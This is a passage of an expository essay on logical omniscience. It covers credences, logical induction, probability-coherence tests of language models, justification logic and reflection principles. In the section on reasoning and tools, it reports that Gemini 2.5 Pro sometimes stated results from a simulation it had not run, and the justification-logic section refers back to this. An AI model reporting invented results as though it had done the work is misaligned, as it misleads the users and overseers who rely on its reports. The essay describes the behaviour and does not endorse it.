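This complicates the idea that implicit belief is what an agent would eventually work out. Suppose the assistant derives free shipping from the rule, then finds the old page, according to which no order ships free. It may reject the rule instead of the page. The rule and the record still entail q, but further reasoning need not lead the assistant to believe q.

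Topics also appear in recent work on ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* restates logical omniscience as three principles about an agent that is not ignorant:

- if A entails B and the agent is not ignorant of A, it is not ignorant of B;
- the agent is not ignorant of any logical truth;
- if A and B are equivalent, the agent is ignorant of both or of neither.

The paper tests these principles for three kinds of ignorance. An agent can be ignorant whether A is true, fail to know A when A is true, or believe A is false when it is true. In standard possible-worlds models, the principle about entailment fails for all three. This mostly reflects how the three are defined, so it is less progress than it sounds. For example, "the order is above 100 euros" entails "the order is above 50 euros". Even a perfect reasoner could know that the order is not above 100 euros but not know whether it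 is above 50. They would then be ignorant whether the second sentence is true, but not whether the first is.

In standard models, the principle about equivalence holds for all three kinds, and the principle about logical truths fails only for the third. Once the models include the topics an agent grasps, all three principles fail for every kind. The paper adapts an example from Stalnaker about William III of England, who could think about whether England would avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France." William could know the first without knowing the second because he did not grasp the topic of nuclear war.

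Language models learn from such a wide range of text that unfamiliar topics probably rarely cause their mistakes, though new product names and a company's internal terms may be exceptions. The shop's assistant grasps the topic of shipping if it grasps the rule, so even in the topic-sensitive models, an assistant that knows the rule and the record must also know whether the order ships free.

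## Degrees of belief for a reasoner that has not finished reasoning

A contestant who has not yet factored 8051 need not have a belief about whether it is prime. He might instead have a credence of 0.4 that it is prime and revise this as he works. Standard probability theory does not allow him this credence, so using its degrees of belief does not avoid logical omniscience.

Credences are coherent if none is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B whenever A and B can't both be true. It follows that every contradiction has credence 0, and that if A entails B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A, because B is true whenever A is. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is therefore certain of every theorem, including that 8051 is 83 × 97.

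Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent reasoner must be as sure of this claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 if it is true, and sure that it is false otherwise. Someone who has not looked up the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, which is incoherent either way. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

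The best-known argument for coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if it doesn't. They pay 1.10 euros for both tickets and get back 1 euro. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The contestant would accept one too, since he would pay 40 cents for a ticket on "8051 is prime", which can never pay out.

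The two cases differ in what the bookmaker has to know. Anyone can see that 0.6 and 0.5 add to more than 1, but only a bookmaker who knows the factors of 8051 can tell which side of the contestant's bet to take. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this point in 1990. The bet shows that the contestant lacks a piece of information, which is not the same as reasoning badly with the information he has.

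### How likely is 8051 to be prime?

The contestant can do better than guess. According to the prime number theorem, about one in ln n whole numbers near a large n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 8051 is about 8.99, a number picked at random near 8051 has about an 11% chance of being prime. Half of these numbers are even and none of those is prime, so seeing that 8051 is odd doubles the chance. A third of the odd numbers are multiples of 3, so ruling out divisibility by 3 multiplies the chance by 3/2, and ruling out divisibility by 5 multiplies it by 5/4.

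| What the contestant has worked out | Credence that 8051 is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 11% |
| 2 does not divide it | 22% |
| 3 does not divide it | 33% |
| 5 does not divide it | 42% |
| It is 83 × 97 | 0% |

Every probability he assigns before the last is incoherent, but each is sensible, and so are the changes between them. Before he checks whether the number is even, he can expect to end up at 22% or 0% with equal probability, which average to the 11% he already has. He treats 8051 as a random draw from the numbers near it and learns about it exactly as a Bayesian would, though its digits already determine every answer.

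His estimate also depends on what else he considers. In the actual contest, the question was strong evidence that the number was not prime, since nobody sets a prime as a factoring problem.

### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed tying the laws of probability to what a person knows. If a person knows that A entails B, their credence in B must be at least as high as their credence in A, but the entailment alone does not require this. Hacking observed that someone can know p, know p→q and know how to use modus ponens, and still not know q because they have not put p and p→q together, which fairly describes the silent shop assistant.

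The proposal permits the contestant's 42%, but it also permits 90%. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, relaxing the law until someone has proved an implication does not determine which credences are reasonable before the proof.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal addressed a problem in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, this counted strongly in the theory's favour. But evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that physicists had learned a new fact, that the theory entails the shift.

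To represent this, Garber added sentences of the form "A entails B" to the language and treated them as basic statements, so that a reasoner can be unsure of them. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory, 0.4 in "the theory entails the shift", and 0.12 in both. When she learns the entailment, her credence in the theory rises to 0.12/0.4, or 0.3. Garber showed that coherent credences of this kind exist, but not that learning an entailment has to raise credence in the theory.

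Garber's reasoner still recognises everything that follows by truth tables alone, including q from p and p→q. The model therefore allows uncertainty about Mercury, but it can't describe a failure to make such a simple inference, as in the example of the shop's assistant.

Haim Gaifman, in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, assigned credences only to a limited stock of sentences. The credences have to be coherent only as far as deductions within that stock can show. If the contestant's stock covers "8051 is prime" and divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, nothing in it conflicts with his 42% credence that 8051 is prime. Once he adds "8051 = 83 × 97", that credence has to be 0. Gaifman's approach fits the example well, but a modeller has to choose the stock, much as Bjerring and Skipper's has to choose the number of steps.

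### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) also addresses which credences are reasonable before a proof is found. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and each day the reasoner announces prices at which anyone may buy or sell these tickets. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes more and more proved sentences.

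The traders are computer programs that respond to the prices. A trader's tickets have a possible value for each way of making sentences true or false that doesn't contradict the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

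This relaxes the ban on Dutch books to allow one-off profits. A trader that knows the factors of 8051 can buy "8051 is not prime" at 58 cents and make 42 cents, but only once, which is not exploitation. To exploit the market, a trader needs a pattern it can keep profiting from. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless series of theorems and the reasoner keeps pricing each new one at 60 cents. A trader can buy a ticket, wait for the proof, collect 40 cents in profit and repeat. To prevent this, prices for such a series must approach 1 dollar, even if the proofs arrive much later than the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

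Their algorithm constructs such prices as follows:

1. It lists all efficient traders and on day n considers the first n.
2. A routine called Budgeter scales down each trader's purchases and sales so that it can never lose more than a fixed budget.
3. A second routine, TradingFirm, combines the traders into one. It includes trader k with every budget b, at a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the firm as a whole can never lose more than 2 dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
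4. A third routine, MarketMaker, works out how the firm would respond to different prices and sets prices at which it can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day. Its gains over all days then stay below 1 dollar, so neither the firm nor any of its traders exploits the market.

In the last step, MarketMaker must find prices that leave the firm almost nothing to gain, however the sentences turn out. This is easy with one sentence and one trader. If the trader buys 0.6 − p tickets at price p, selling when this number is negative, it does nothing at a price of 0.6. If it buys one ticket at any price, MarketMaker charges 1 dollar and the trader cannot profit. For many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, provided the trades change continuously with the prices. If a trader instead switched suddenly from buying to selling at 0.6, no price would be safe.

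### What the criterion leaves open

Over time, the price of every sentence settles, and the final prices are coherent. Theorems end up at 1, contradictions at 0, and sentences that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute strictly in between. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, traders in a simpler market that paid out only on proof would be betting on whether a sentence is provable. Logical induction instead considers every assignment of truth values that respects the basic logical connectives, so an unprovable sentence can keep a price above 0, and the prices of a sentence and its negation can still add to 1.

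Some of a logical inductor's guarantees apply while it is still reasoning. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. It also learns not to expect its later prices to be higher or lower on average than today's, like the contestant who averages 22% and 0%.

But these guarantees hold only in the limit or over infinite sequences of sentences. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a logical inductor may price "8051 is prime" at 99 cents for the first million days. Likewise, no finite set of answers from a language model could show that the model violates the criterion.

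The algorithm is also far too slow to describe a real system such as a shop's assistant, which has to answer within seconds. MarketMaker finds its prices by trying possible price lists one after another until one works. For each list, it checks every relevant way of making the traded sentences true or false, and k sentences can have up to 2ᵏ of these. It repeats this every day for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "ultimately impractical". Still, logical induction proves that a computable reasoner can have well-behaved credences in claims it has not yet proved, which had been in doubt.

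### Likely claims with an unlikely conjunction

If believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold, even a coherent agent need not believe what follows from its beliefs, as the parcel's two premises showed. With more premises, the gap can be much wider. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the agent has a credence of 0.95 in each of fourteen independent claims. It believes all fourteen, but its credence that they are all true is

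0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

The agent doesn't believe the conjunction, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that at least one of the claims is false. Writers are often in this position when they believe each statement in their book but apologise in the preface for the errors that surely remain, a puzzle that the logician David Makinson published in 1965. With a higher threshold, the same problem arises with more claims, since 69 independent claims at 0.99 also have a conjunction just below one half. A logically omniscient agent therefore violates closure under conjunction here, although that closure takes a single step and so looked like one of the harmless forms of logical omniscience.

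The problem does not arise with one premise, because a coherent agent's credence in a conclusion is never lower than its credence in a premise that entails it. With several premises, the agent's doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of its doubts about the premises. For the fourteen claims that sum is 0.70, so the agent's credence in their conjunction is at least 0.30, even if the claims are not independent.

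This helps decide when a failure of closure is a fault. If the shop's assistant has a credence of 0.95 in the rule and 0.95 in the record, its credence in free shipping must be at least 0.90, so uncertainty does not justify the charge of 4.90 euros. If free shipping instead depended on fourteen conditions, such as value, weight and destination, the assistant could believe that the order meets each one and still reasonably expect a charge. The mixture of three views about the parcel is also coherent. Its credences in p and p→q are 2/3 each, so its credence in q must be at least 1/3, and it is exactly 1/3. Tests that record only yes or no cannot distinguish these cases from errors of logic.

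### Whether models' probabilities fit together

The earliest tests used small or now outdated models. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that could only state the order of 200 items. The models' credences were inconsistent even though each training text was consistent. Their credences became more coherent after further training on texts the models had written themselves. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the judgements of four models broke the laws of probability in ways that resemble human errors.

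Recent studies agree that showing a model related questions together greatly affects how coherent its probabilities are. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. They checked whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes added up to 1, whether an event was ever more probable than one it entails, and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. With each question in a separate conversation, the models failed in more than half of the scenarios on almost every check. With the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

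Those figures count failures regardless of size. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the failures by computing the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to its falling in the next, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who spreads a stake of 1 equally over three bets gains a third of the difference, about 0.011, whatever the stock does. This measure also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one probability moves.

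Fifteen models each answered 14 questions about the next day's return, in separate sessions, for each of 100 stock-date pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, had the lowest average profit, 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 were among those in between. On average, making GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent would require changing each by at most about 0.2 percentage points, compared with up to about 20 points for Mistral's. The models differed much less in accuracy.

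Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect and could raise the profit tenfold. Two of the most damaging were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Such remarks probably increase incoherence by raising the answer to every question, including questions about opposite outcomes. When the model answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

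Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the laws of probability but have no lasting representation that different conversations share. That seems right, though coherence within one conversation is easier to achieve than it looks. A model that has already written that the probability of rain is 0.40 can subtract from 1 to get the probability of no rain. The two answers then fit together because the model did the arithmetic, and they are little evidence of what it would have said if someone had asked the second question first.

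The method used to measure a credence also affects the result. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, a simple version of the Minimal Assent Connection. The average difference was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words. By the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this kind of check almost perfectly.

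Probes of a model's internal states give a similar picture. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities it reads from activations are rarely exactly coherent, but that a modest adjustment is generally enough to make them so. Like Andrews and Sarkar, the paper treats coherence as a matter of degree. It also distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs, so a belief held with high credence may still change in response to related information.

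### Whether models learn as Bayes' theorem requires

Coherence at one moment does not settle how credences should change. By Bayes' theorem, when evidence arrives, the odds between two hypotheses should be multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with token probabilities. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they compare

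expected change = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed change = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

All the probabilities come from the model itself, so the test measures whether its credences are consistent with one another, not whether they are true of the speaker. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes across 6,460 comparisons. It was positive for every model and generally rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights.

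The changes were consistently too small, which a high correlation does not rule out. For the Qwen model, the observed changes grew only 0.48 times as fast as the expected ones, and for the others they grew even more slowly. If the evidence should have multiplied the odds on Austen by four, the Qwen model would typically have multiplied them by about two. Imran and colleagues suspect this is partly because the sentences they used as evidence were much less probable than the authors' names. All the models were small and had only learned to predict text, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since adapted the coefficient to games and applies it both to the beliefs a model states and to those a probe finds.

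Violating Bayes' theorem is not always a disadvantage. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb that often did better on the task. Their explanation is that the models' own probabilities describe the world poorly, so calculating exactly from them gives a coherent but bad answer.

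Another test needs no outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies how a model's probabilities change as it conditions on its own outputs. For a Bayesian learner, the average of its possible future credences equals its present one. This is the martingale property, and the contestant's 11% has it. On multiple-choice questions, the models' probabilities drifted at first and then settled into a coherent distribution. *From Drift to Coherence* also reports that giving the model initial answers in the prompt, or training it to avoid the drift, made its predictions more coherent without reducing their accuracy.

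Reasoning and tools make the largest difference. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial science in which a model uses up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt contains every probability needed to calculate the right answer. Without written reasoning, all five models departed far from Bayes' theorem, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability on average than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. Its remaining difficulty, like the contestant's, was carrying out the calculation, since it already knew everything it needed.

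In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer, so one has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation, and its probabilities came close to the correct ones.

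## Justification logic and its evidence terms

Gemini 2.5 Pro could report the same probability whether it ran a simulation or invented the results. A model of belief that records only the probability treats both cases alike. The formula □F likewise represents that an agent believes F, but not why. Justification logic adds the reason by replacing □F with t:F, which reads "t is a justification for F". The justification term t is a formal name for a piece of evidence or a proof.

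Justification logic makes belief depend on whether there is an evidence term for the claim. This is closer to how people defend a claim than Hintikka's models, where belief depends on all the remaining worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), someone says that Abraham Lincoln was tall, and a listener asks how they know. The speaker would mention books and photographs, not that Lincoln is tall in every situation compatible with their knowledge.

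### Building terms

The simplest terms are single letters. Variables such as x and y stand for unspecified evidence, while constants such as a and b stand for the justification of principles the agent accepts without further argument, usually axioms of logic. Operations combine terms into longer ones. Since t:F is itself a formula, a term can justify a claim about another term.

The main operation is application, written as a dot. Its axiom is

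s:(F→G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G).

If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then s·t justifies G. Replacing each term with □ gives the distribution axiom, which underlies closure under entailment.

In the parcel example, let r be the shop's rule, which justifies p→q ("if this order is above 50 euros, it ships free"), and let d be the order record, which justifies p. Then:

1. r:(p→q) (assumption)
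2. d:p (assumption)
3. r:(p→q) → (d:p → [r·d]:q) (application axiom)
4. d:p → [r·d]:q (from 1 and 3)
5. [r·d]:q (from 2 and 4)

Distribution would have given only □q. The term r·d also shows that the conclusion depends on the rule and the record. If the customer disputes the answer, the staff know which two documents to check.

Suppose instead that the document search fails to return the rule. The assistant then has only d:p, and no formula t:q follows, even if the order does ship free.

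The other basic operation is sum, with the axioms s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains enough to justify F, so does the pair. Unlike application, sum only pools evidence and draws no new conclusion from it. The application and sum axioms, together with classical propositional logic and modus ponens, make up the basic system, J₀.

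### Which axioms the agent accepts

J₀ describes an extremely sceptical agent. The logic has no theorem of the form t:F, so the agent does not accept even the axioms of logic as justified. The agent can only draw conditional conclusions, such as "if r justifies p→q and d justifies p, then r·d justifies q". If v justifies p∧q, the agent still has no term that justifies p, because it would first need a justification for (p∧q)→p.

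A constant specification supplies justifications for axioms. It is a list of formulas like a:((p∧q)→p), each of which assigns a constant to an axiom. If this formula is on the list and v justifies p∧q, application gives [a·v]:p. The list can also contain b:(a:((p∧q)→p)), which means that the agent accepts as justified that a justifies the axiom.

| Constant specification | What the agent accepts as justified |
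|---|---|
| Empty | No axioms |
| Finite | The axioms on a finite list |
| Axiomatically appropriate | Every axiom, and every statement on the list that a constant justifies something |
| Total | The same, with every constant justifying every axiom |

A single derivation uses only finitely many constants, so a finite list is always enough for it.

A constant specification lists the axioms an agent can justify, so the modeller can leave some out. Necessitation does not allow this, because it makes the agent believe every logical truth. Leaving out what an agent needs to get from p→q to its contrapositive, ¬q→¬p, would describe a reasoner who can apply a rule forwards but not backwards. Gu and Chen found something similar in GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, but it still handled both forms in most families. An axiom is either on the list or not, so no list describes a model that succeeds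 most of the time.

If the specification is axiomatically appropriate, every theorem F has a term t such that t:F is also a theorem. This is the internalization theorem. The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation of F:

- If F is an axiom or a member of the constant specification, the specification contains c:F for some constant c.
- Otherwise, F comes from two earlier lines, X→F and X, by modus ponens. Their derivations are shorter, so there are terms s and t with s:(X→F) and t:X. By the application axiom, [s·t]:F.

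The proof also shows how to construct the term. Take p→p, which many systems derive from longer axioms. Suppose that

- a justifies (p→((p→p)→p)) → ((p→(p→p))→(p→p));
- b justifies p→((p→p)→p);
- c justifies p→(p→p).

Applying a to b gives a justification for (p→(p→p))→(p→p), and applying the result to c gives [[a·b]·c]:(p→p). Each dot is one use of modus ponens, so the term compactly records the derivation. Artemov and Kuznets use the size of such terms to measure the effort of reasoning.

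### Evidence that is true and evidence that someone has checked

The basic logic allows justifications that mislead. For justifications that guarantee truth, logicians add the factivity axiom, t:F → F. It clearly holds for mathematical proofs, but not for a shop's documents. Suppose the old page, o, justifies ¬q, and read ¬q as q→⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. Application then gives

[o·[r·d]]:⊥.

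At least one of the three documents is not factive, because p→q, p and ¬q cannot all be true. The logic does not determine which document is wrong.

Without factivity, such conflicts do not make the logic inconsistent. The agent may still have a justification for every formula, since e:(⊥→F) yields the term e·[o·[r·d]] for any F. But the problem is easier to isolate than in a possible-worlds model, because any term that uses the contradiction must contain r, d and o. The shop can discard the terms that contain all three and keep r·d.

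Another operation represents checking. If t justifies F, then !t justifies the claim that it does:

t:F → !t:(t:F).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of !t include a referee's report that a proof in a paper is correct, the output of a program that has verified a formal proof, and a formal proof that t is a proof of F.

Some logics add an operation ? for failed checks, with the axiom ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F), but no such operation exists for formal proofs. Since ?t depends only on t, it would have to be a single proof covering all of the infinitely many formulas that t does not prove. Real proof checkers take both the proof and the formula as input. Checking a citation likewise requires both the document and the claim, because a document can support one claim and not another.

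The Logic of Proofs (LP) is J₀ with every axiom justified, plus factivity and the ! operation. The logician Sergei Artemov introduced LP, the first justification logic, in 1995.

### Two reasons to believe in a barn

In an example from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, a driver passes through an area with many papier-mâché barns and does not know about them. The driver happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most people would hesitate to call this true belief knowledge, since the driver would have believed the same of a fake. However, the barn is red and none of the fakes is red, so the driver does seem to know that it is a red barn. The driver therefore appears to know that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn, even though the second claim obviously follows from the first.

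Let B be "the object is a barn" and R "the object is red". Ordinary epistemic logic has a single formula, □B, for the driver's belief in a barn, and the story seems to require that this belief both is and is not knowledge. Justification logic has a formula for each reason:

1. u:B (the driver sees something shaped like a barn)
2. v:(B∧R) (the driver sees something shaped like a barn and red)
3. a:((B∧R)→B) (an axiom of logic)
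4. [a·v]:B (from 2 and 3 by application)

The driver has two justifications for B, u and a·v. u does not give knowledge, but a·v does, because v gives knowledge and a justifies a logical truth. Closure only requires that the driver know the conclusion through a·v, so u's failure to give knowledge is not a counterexample.

This describes the case well, but the verdicts about which belief is knowledge come from the story, since nothing in u:B or [a·v]:B marks either one as knowledge. A philosopher who rejects closure can accept the whole derivation and still deny that a·v gives knowledge of B. The formalisation shows that closure is compatible with the story, but it doesn't show that closure is correct.

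The shop's assistant may answer "free" because it combined the rule with the record, or because it misread an expired promotion. A test that only counts correct answers treats both cases the same.

Bertrand Russell described a similar case in 1912. A man believes that the late prime minister's last name began with B, which is true, since he was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman. But the man believes it because he thinks the late prime minister was Balfour. B stands for the claim about the name, w for the wrong reason and g for the good one. From g:B and g:B→B we get B. Since anything implies a true statement, w:B→B follows too, which makes the wrong reason look factive.

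The remedy is to drop g:B from the assumptions and keep only w:B and g:B→B. Then w:B→B no longer follows, because B could be false while the man still has his wrong reason and nobody has the good one.

### Worlds with an evidence function

In 2005 Melvin Fitting combined Hintikka's possible worlds with an idea from Alexey Mkrtychev, the evidence function. For each term and formula, this function gives the worlds in which the term is admissible evidence for the formula. Admissible evidence is like evidence in court, which a jury should consider but need not find conclusive. The formula t:F is true in a world w when

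- t is admissible evidence for F in w, and
- F is true in every world that R links to w.

A justification can therefore fail in two ways. Suppose the only world left open is one where the order is above 50 euros and ships free. The old page may be admissible evidence for ¬q, but o:¬q is false because ¬q is false in that world. The record alone is not admissible evidence for q, so d:q is false even though q is true there.

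The evidence function must be closed under application and sum. If s is admissible for F→G and t is admissible for F, then s·t must be admissible for G. The term s+t must be admissible for anything that s or t is admissible for. The constants in the specification must be admissible for their axioms in every world.

One of these models proves the earlier claim about the assistant that never received the rule. Take a single world, linked to itself, in which p and q are both true. Let the constant specification be empty, and let d, and sums that contain d, be admissible evidence for p. No other term is evidence for anything. The condition on application holds because no term is evidence for an implication. Since q is true in the only world, □q is true, but t:q is false for every term t. This model might suit a case where the shop's information as a whole establishes q but the assistant has no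 evidence for it.

Awareness models are similar but use an awareness set instead of an evidence function. An awareness set can contain any sentences, whereas the conditions on evidence link terms to one another, so an agent with terms for p→q and p also has one for q. This makes the evidence function a better account of reasoning, but it also restores closure under modus ponens.

Unlike neighbourhood models, evidence functions can also distinguish sentences that are true in the same worlds. A proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although both statements are true in every possible world. But if u justifies "X if and only if Y" and v justifies X, an agent that accepts the axioms of logic can use u and v to build a term that justifies Y.

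Modular models, another kind of semantics, interpret each term as the set of formulas it supports. The set for s·t must contain G whenever the set for s contains F→G and the set for t contains F. These models suit a deployed system with a store of documents, since one can treat each document as the set of claims it supports.

### From ordinary belief to explicit reasons

Replacing every term in a theorem of justification logic with □ gives a theorem of ordinary epistemic logic. The realization theorem is the converse. For K, the basic logic of belief, an algorithm can replace each □ in any theorem with a term so that the result is a theorem of justification logic. Distribution, for instance, becomes the application axiom.

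A second example shows why the logic needs sums. In ordinary epistemic logic, an agent that believes A or believes B also believes "A or B":

(□A ∨ □B) → □(A∨B).

Let x and y be possible justifications for A and B, and let a and b justify the logical truths A→(A∨B) and B→(A∨B). If x justifies A, then a·x justifies "A or B". If y justifies B, then b·y does. One term has to cover both cases, and the sum does this:

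(x:A ∨ y:B) → [a·x + b·y]:(A∨B).

If the shop ships free for large orders or for members, this term justifies "the order is large or the customer is a member" whether the assistant has evidence of the order's size or of the customer's membership.

Realization theorems connect LP with S4, the standard logic of knowledge, and link infinitely many other pairs of justification and modal logics. Roman Kuznets proved that realizing some theorems of S4 requires self-referential constants, where a constant c justifies a statement that mentions c. Theorems of the basic modal logic K can be realized without them.

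The theorem is a mixed result for logical omniscience. Moving to explicit reasons preserves all the principles of ordinary epistemic logic, including the ones that make agents omniscient.

### What is provable, and what t proves

In 1933 Kurt Gödel proposed reading □F in S4 as "F is provable". The S4 axiom □F→F then means that whatever is provable is true. This conflicts with Gödel's earlier work if "provable" means provable in one formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

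By necessitation, S4 also contains □(□F→F), so PA would have to prove □F→F. When F is 0 = 1, □F→F means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result: if PA proves □F→F, then PA already proves F. It follows from the second incompleteness theorem:

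1. Suppose PA proves □F→F.
2. Add ¬F to PA as a new axiom. The larger system proves ¬□F, which means that PA does not prove F.
3. If PA does not prove F, then adding ¬F to PA produces no contradiction. The larger system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, the larger system must be inconsistent. PA together with ¬F leads to a contradiction, so PA proves F.

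PA can therefore prove "if F is provable, F is true" only when it can prove F anyway.

The situation changes when the formula names a specific proof. Let n:F mean that the number n encodes a proof of F in PA. A program can check this line by line. For every particular n and F, PA proves n:F→F, and there are only two cases:

- If n encodes a proof of F, PA proves F, and n:F→F follows.
- If it does not, the check is a finite calculation that PA can carry out. PA then proves ¬n:F, and n:F→F follows again.

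Gödel pointed this out in a 1938 lecture in Vienna, first published in 1995. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov 2025) calls n:F→F explicit reflection and □F→F implicit reflection.

PA proves each separate case, but this does not give it a proof of the general principle □F→F. □F means that some number encodes a proof of F, so PA would need a single argument covering all numbers, whereas it proves each case by a different calculation. PA's axioms are also true in nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and extra "infinite" ones. In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although it doesn't encode an actual proof.

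For the same reason, the logic of provability has no realization theorem like the one for S4. It contains Löb's principle, □(□F→F)→□F, which would become x:(s:F→F) → t:F with terms. If F is a contradiction, the left side is true for a suitable x, since s:F→F is an instance of the factivity axiom, but the right side would make t a proof of a contradiction.

Logicians can still combine both notions in one system. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) lists axioms that link them, such as t:F→□F (if t proves F, then F is provable) and ¬t:F→□¬t:F (if t does not prove F, then it is provable that t does not prove F).

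### Agents that rely on their own proofs

An agent that reasons in PA can accept a theorem F once it has a proof t of F, because it can check t and apply t:F→F. This step adds nothing new, since t was already a proof of F. But the agent cannot prove in advance that everything it will prove is true, so it has no general argument for relying on proofs it has not seen.

This matters when one system hands over to another. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a version of HOL, a formal logic used for verified mathematics and software, inside HOL itself. To show that whatever the inner version proves is true in the outer one, they added a strong assumption from set theory. The inner version cannot use that assumption again to justify trust in a further version. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to verify and install its own replacement, since the replacement should be able to do the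 same.

Artemov (1998), in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, argues that any verification system with certain basic properties, including soundness and extensibility, needs some reflection rule. A rule based on provability leads to a tower of theories, each of which needs a further one to justify it. A rule based on explicit proofs avoids this because the system can verify the rule from within, provided it checks each proof as it arrives.

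Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes something similar for programs that modify themselves, where every modification must carry a proof. This removes the need to trust the modification's author, which could be a language model. But the proof covers only the property it states, and a modification to the proof checker would need particular care.

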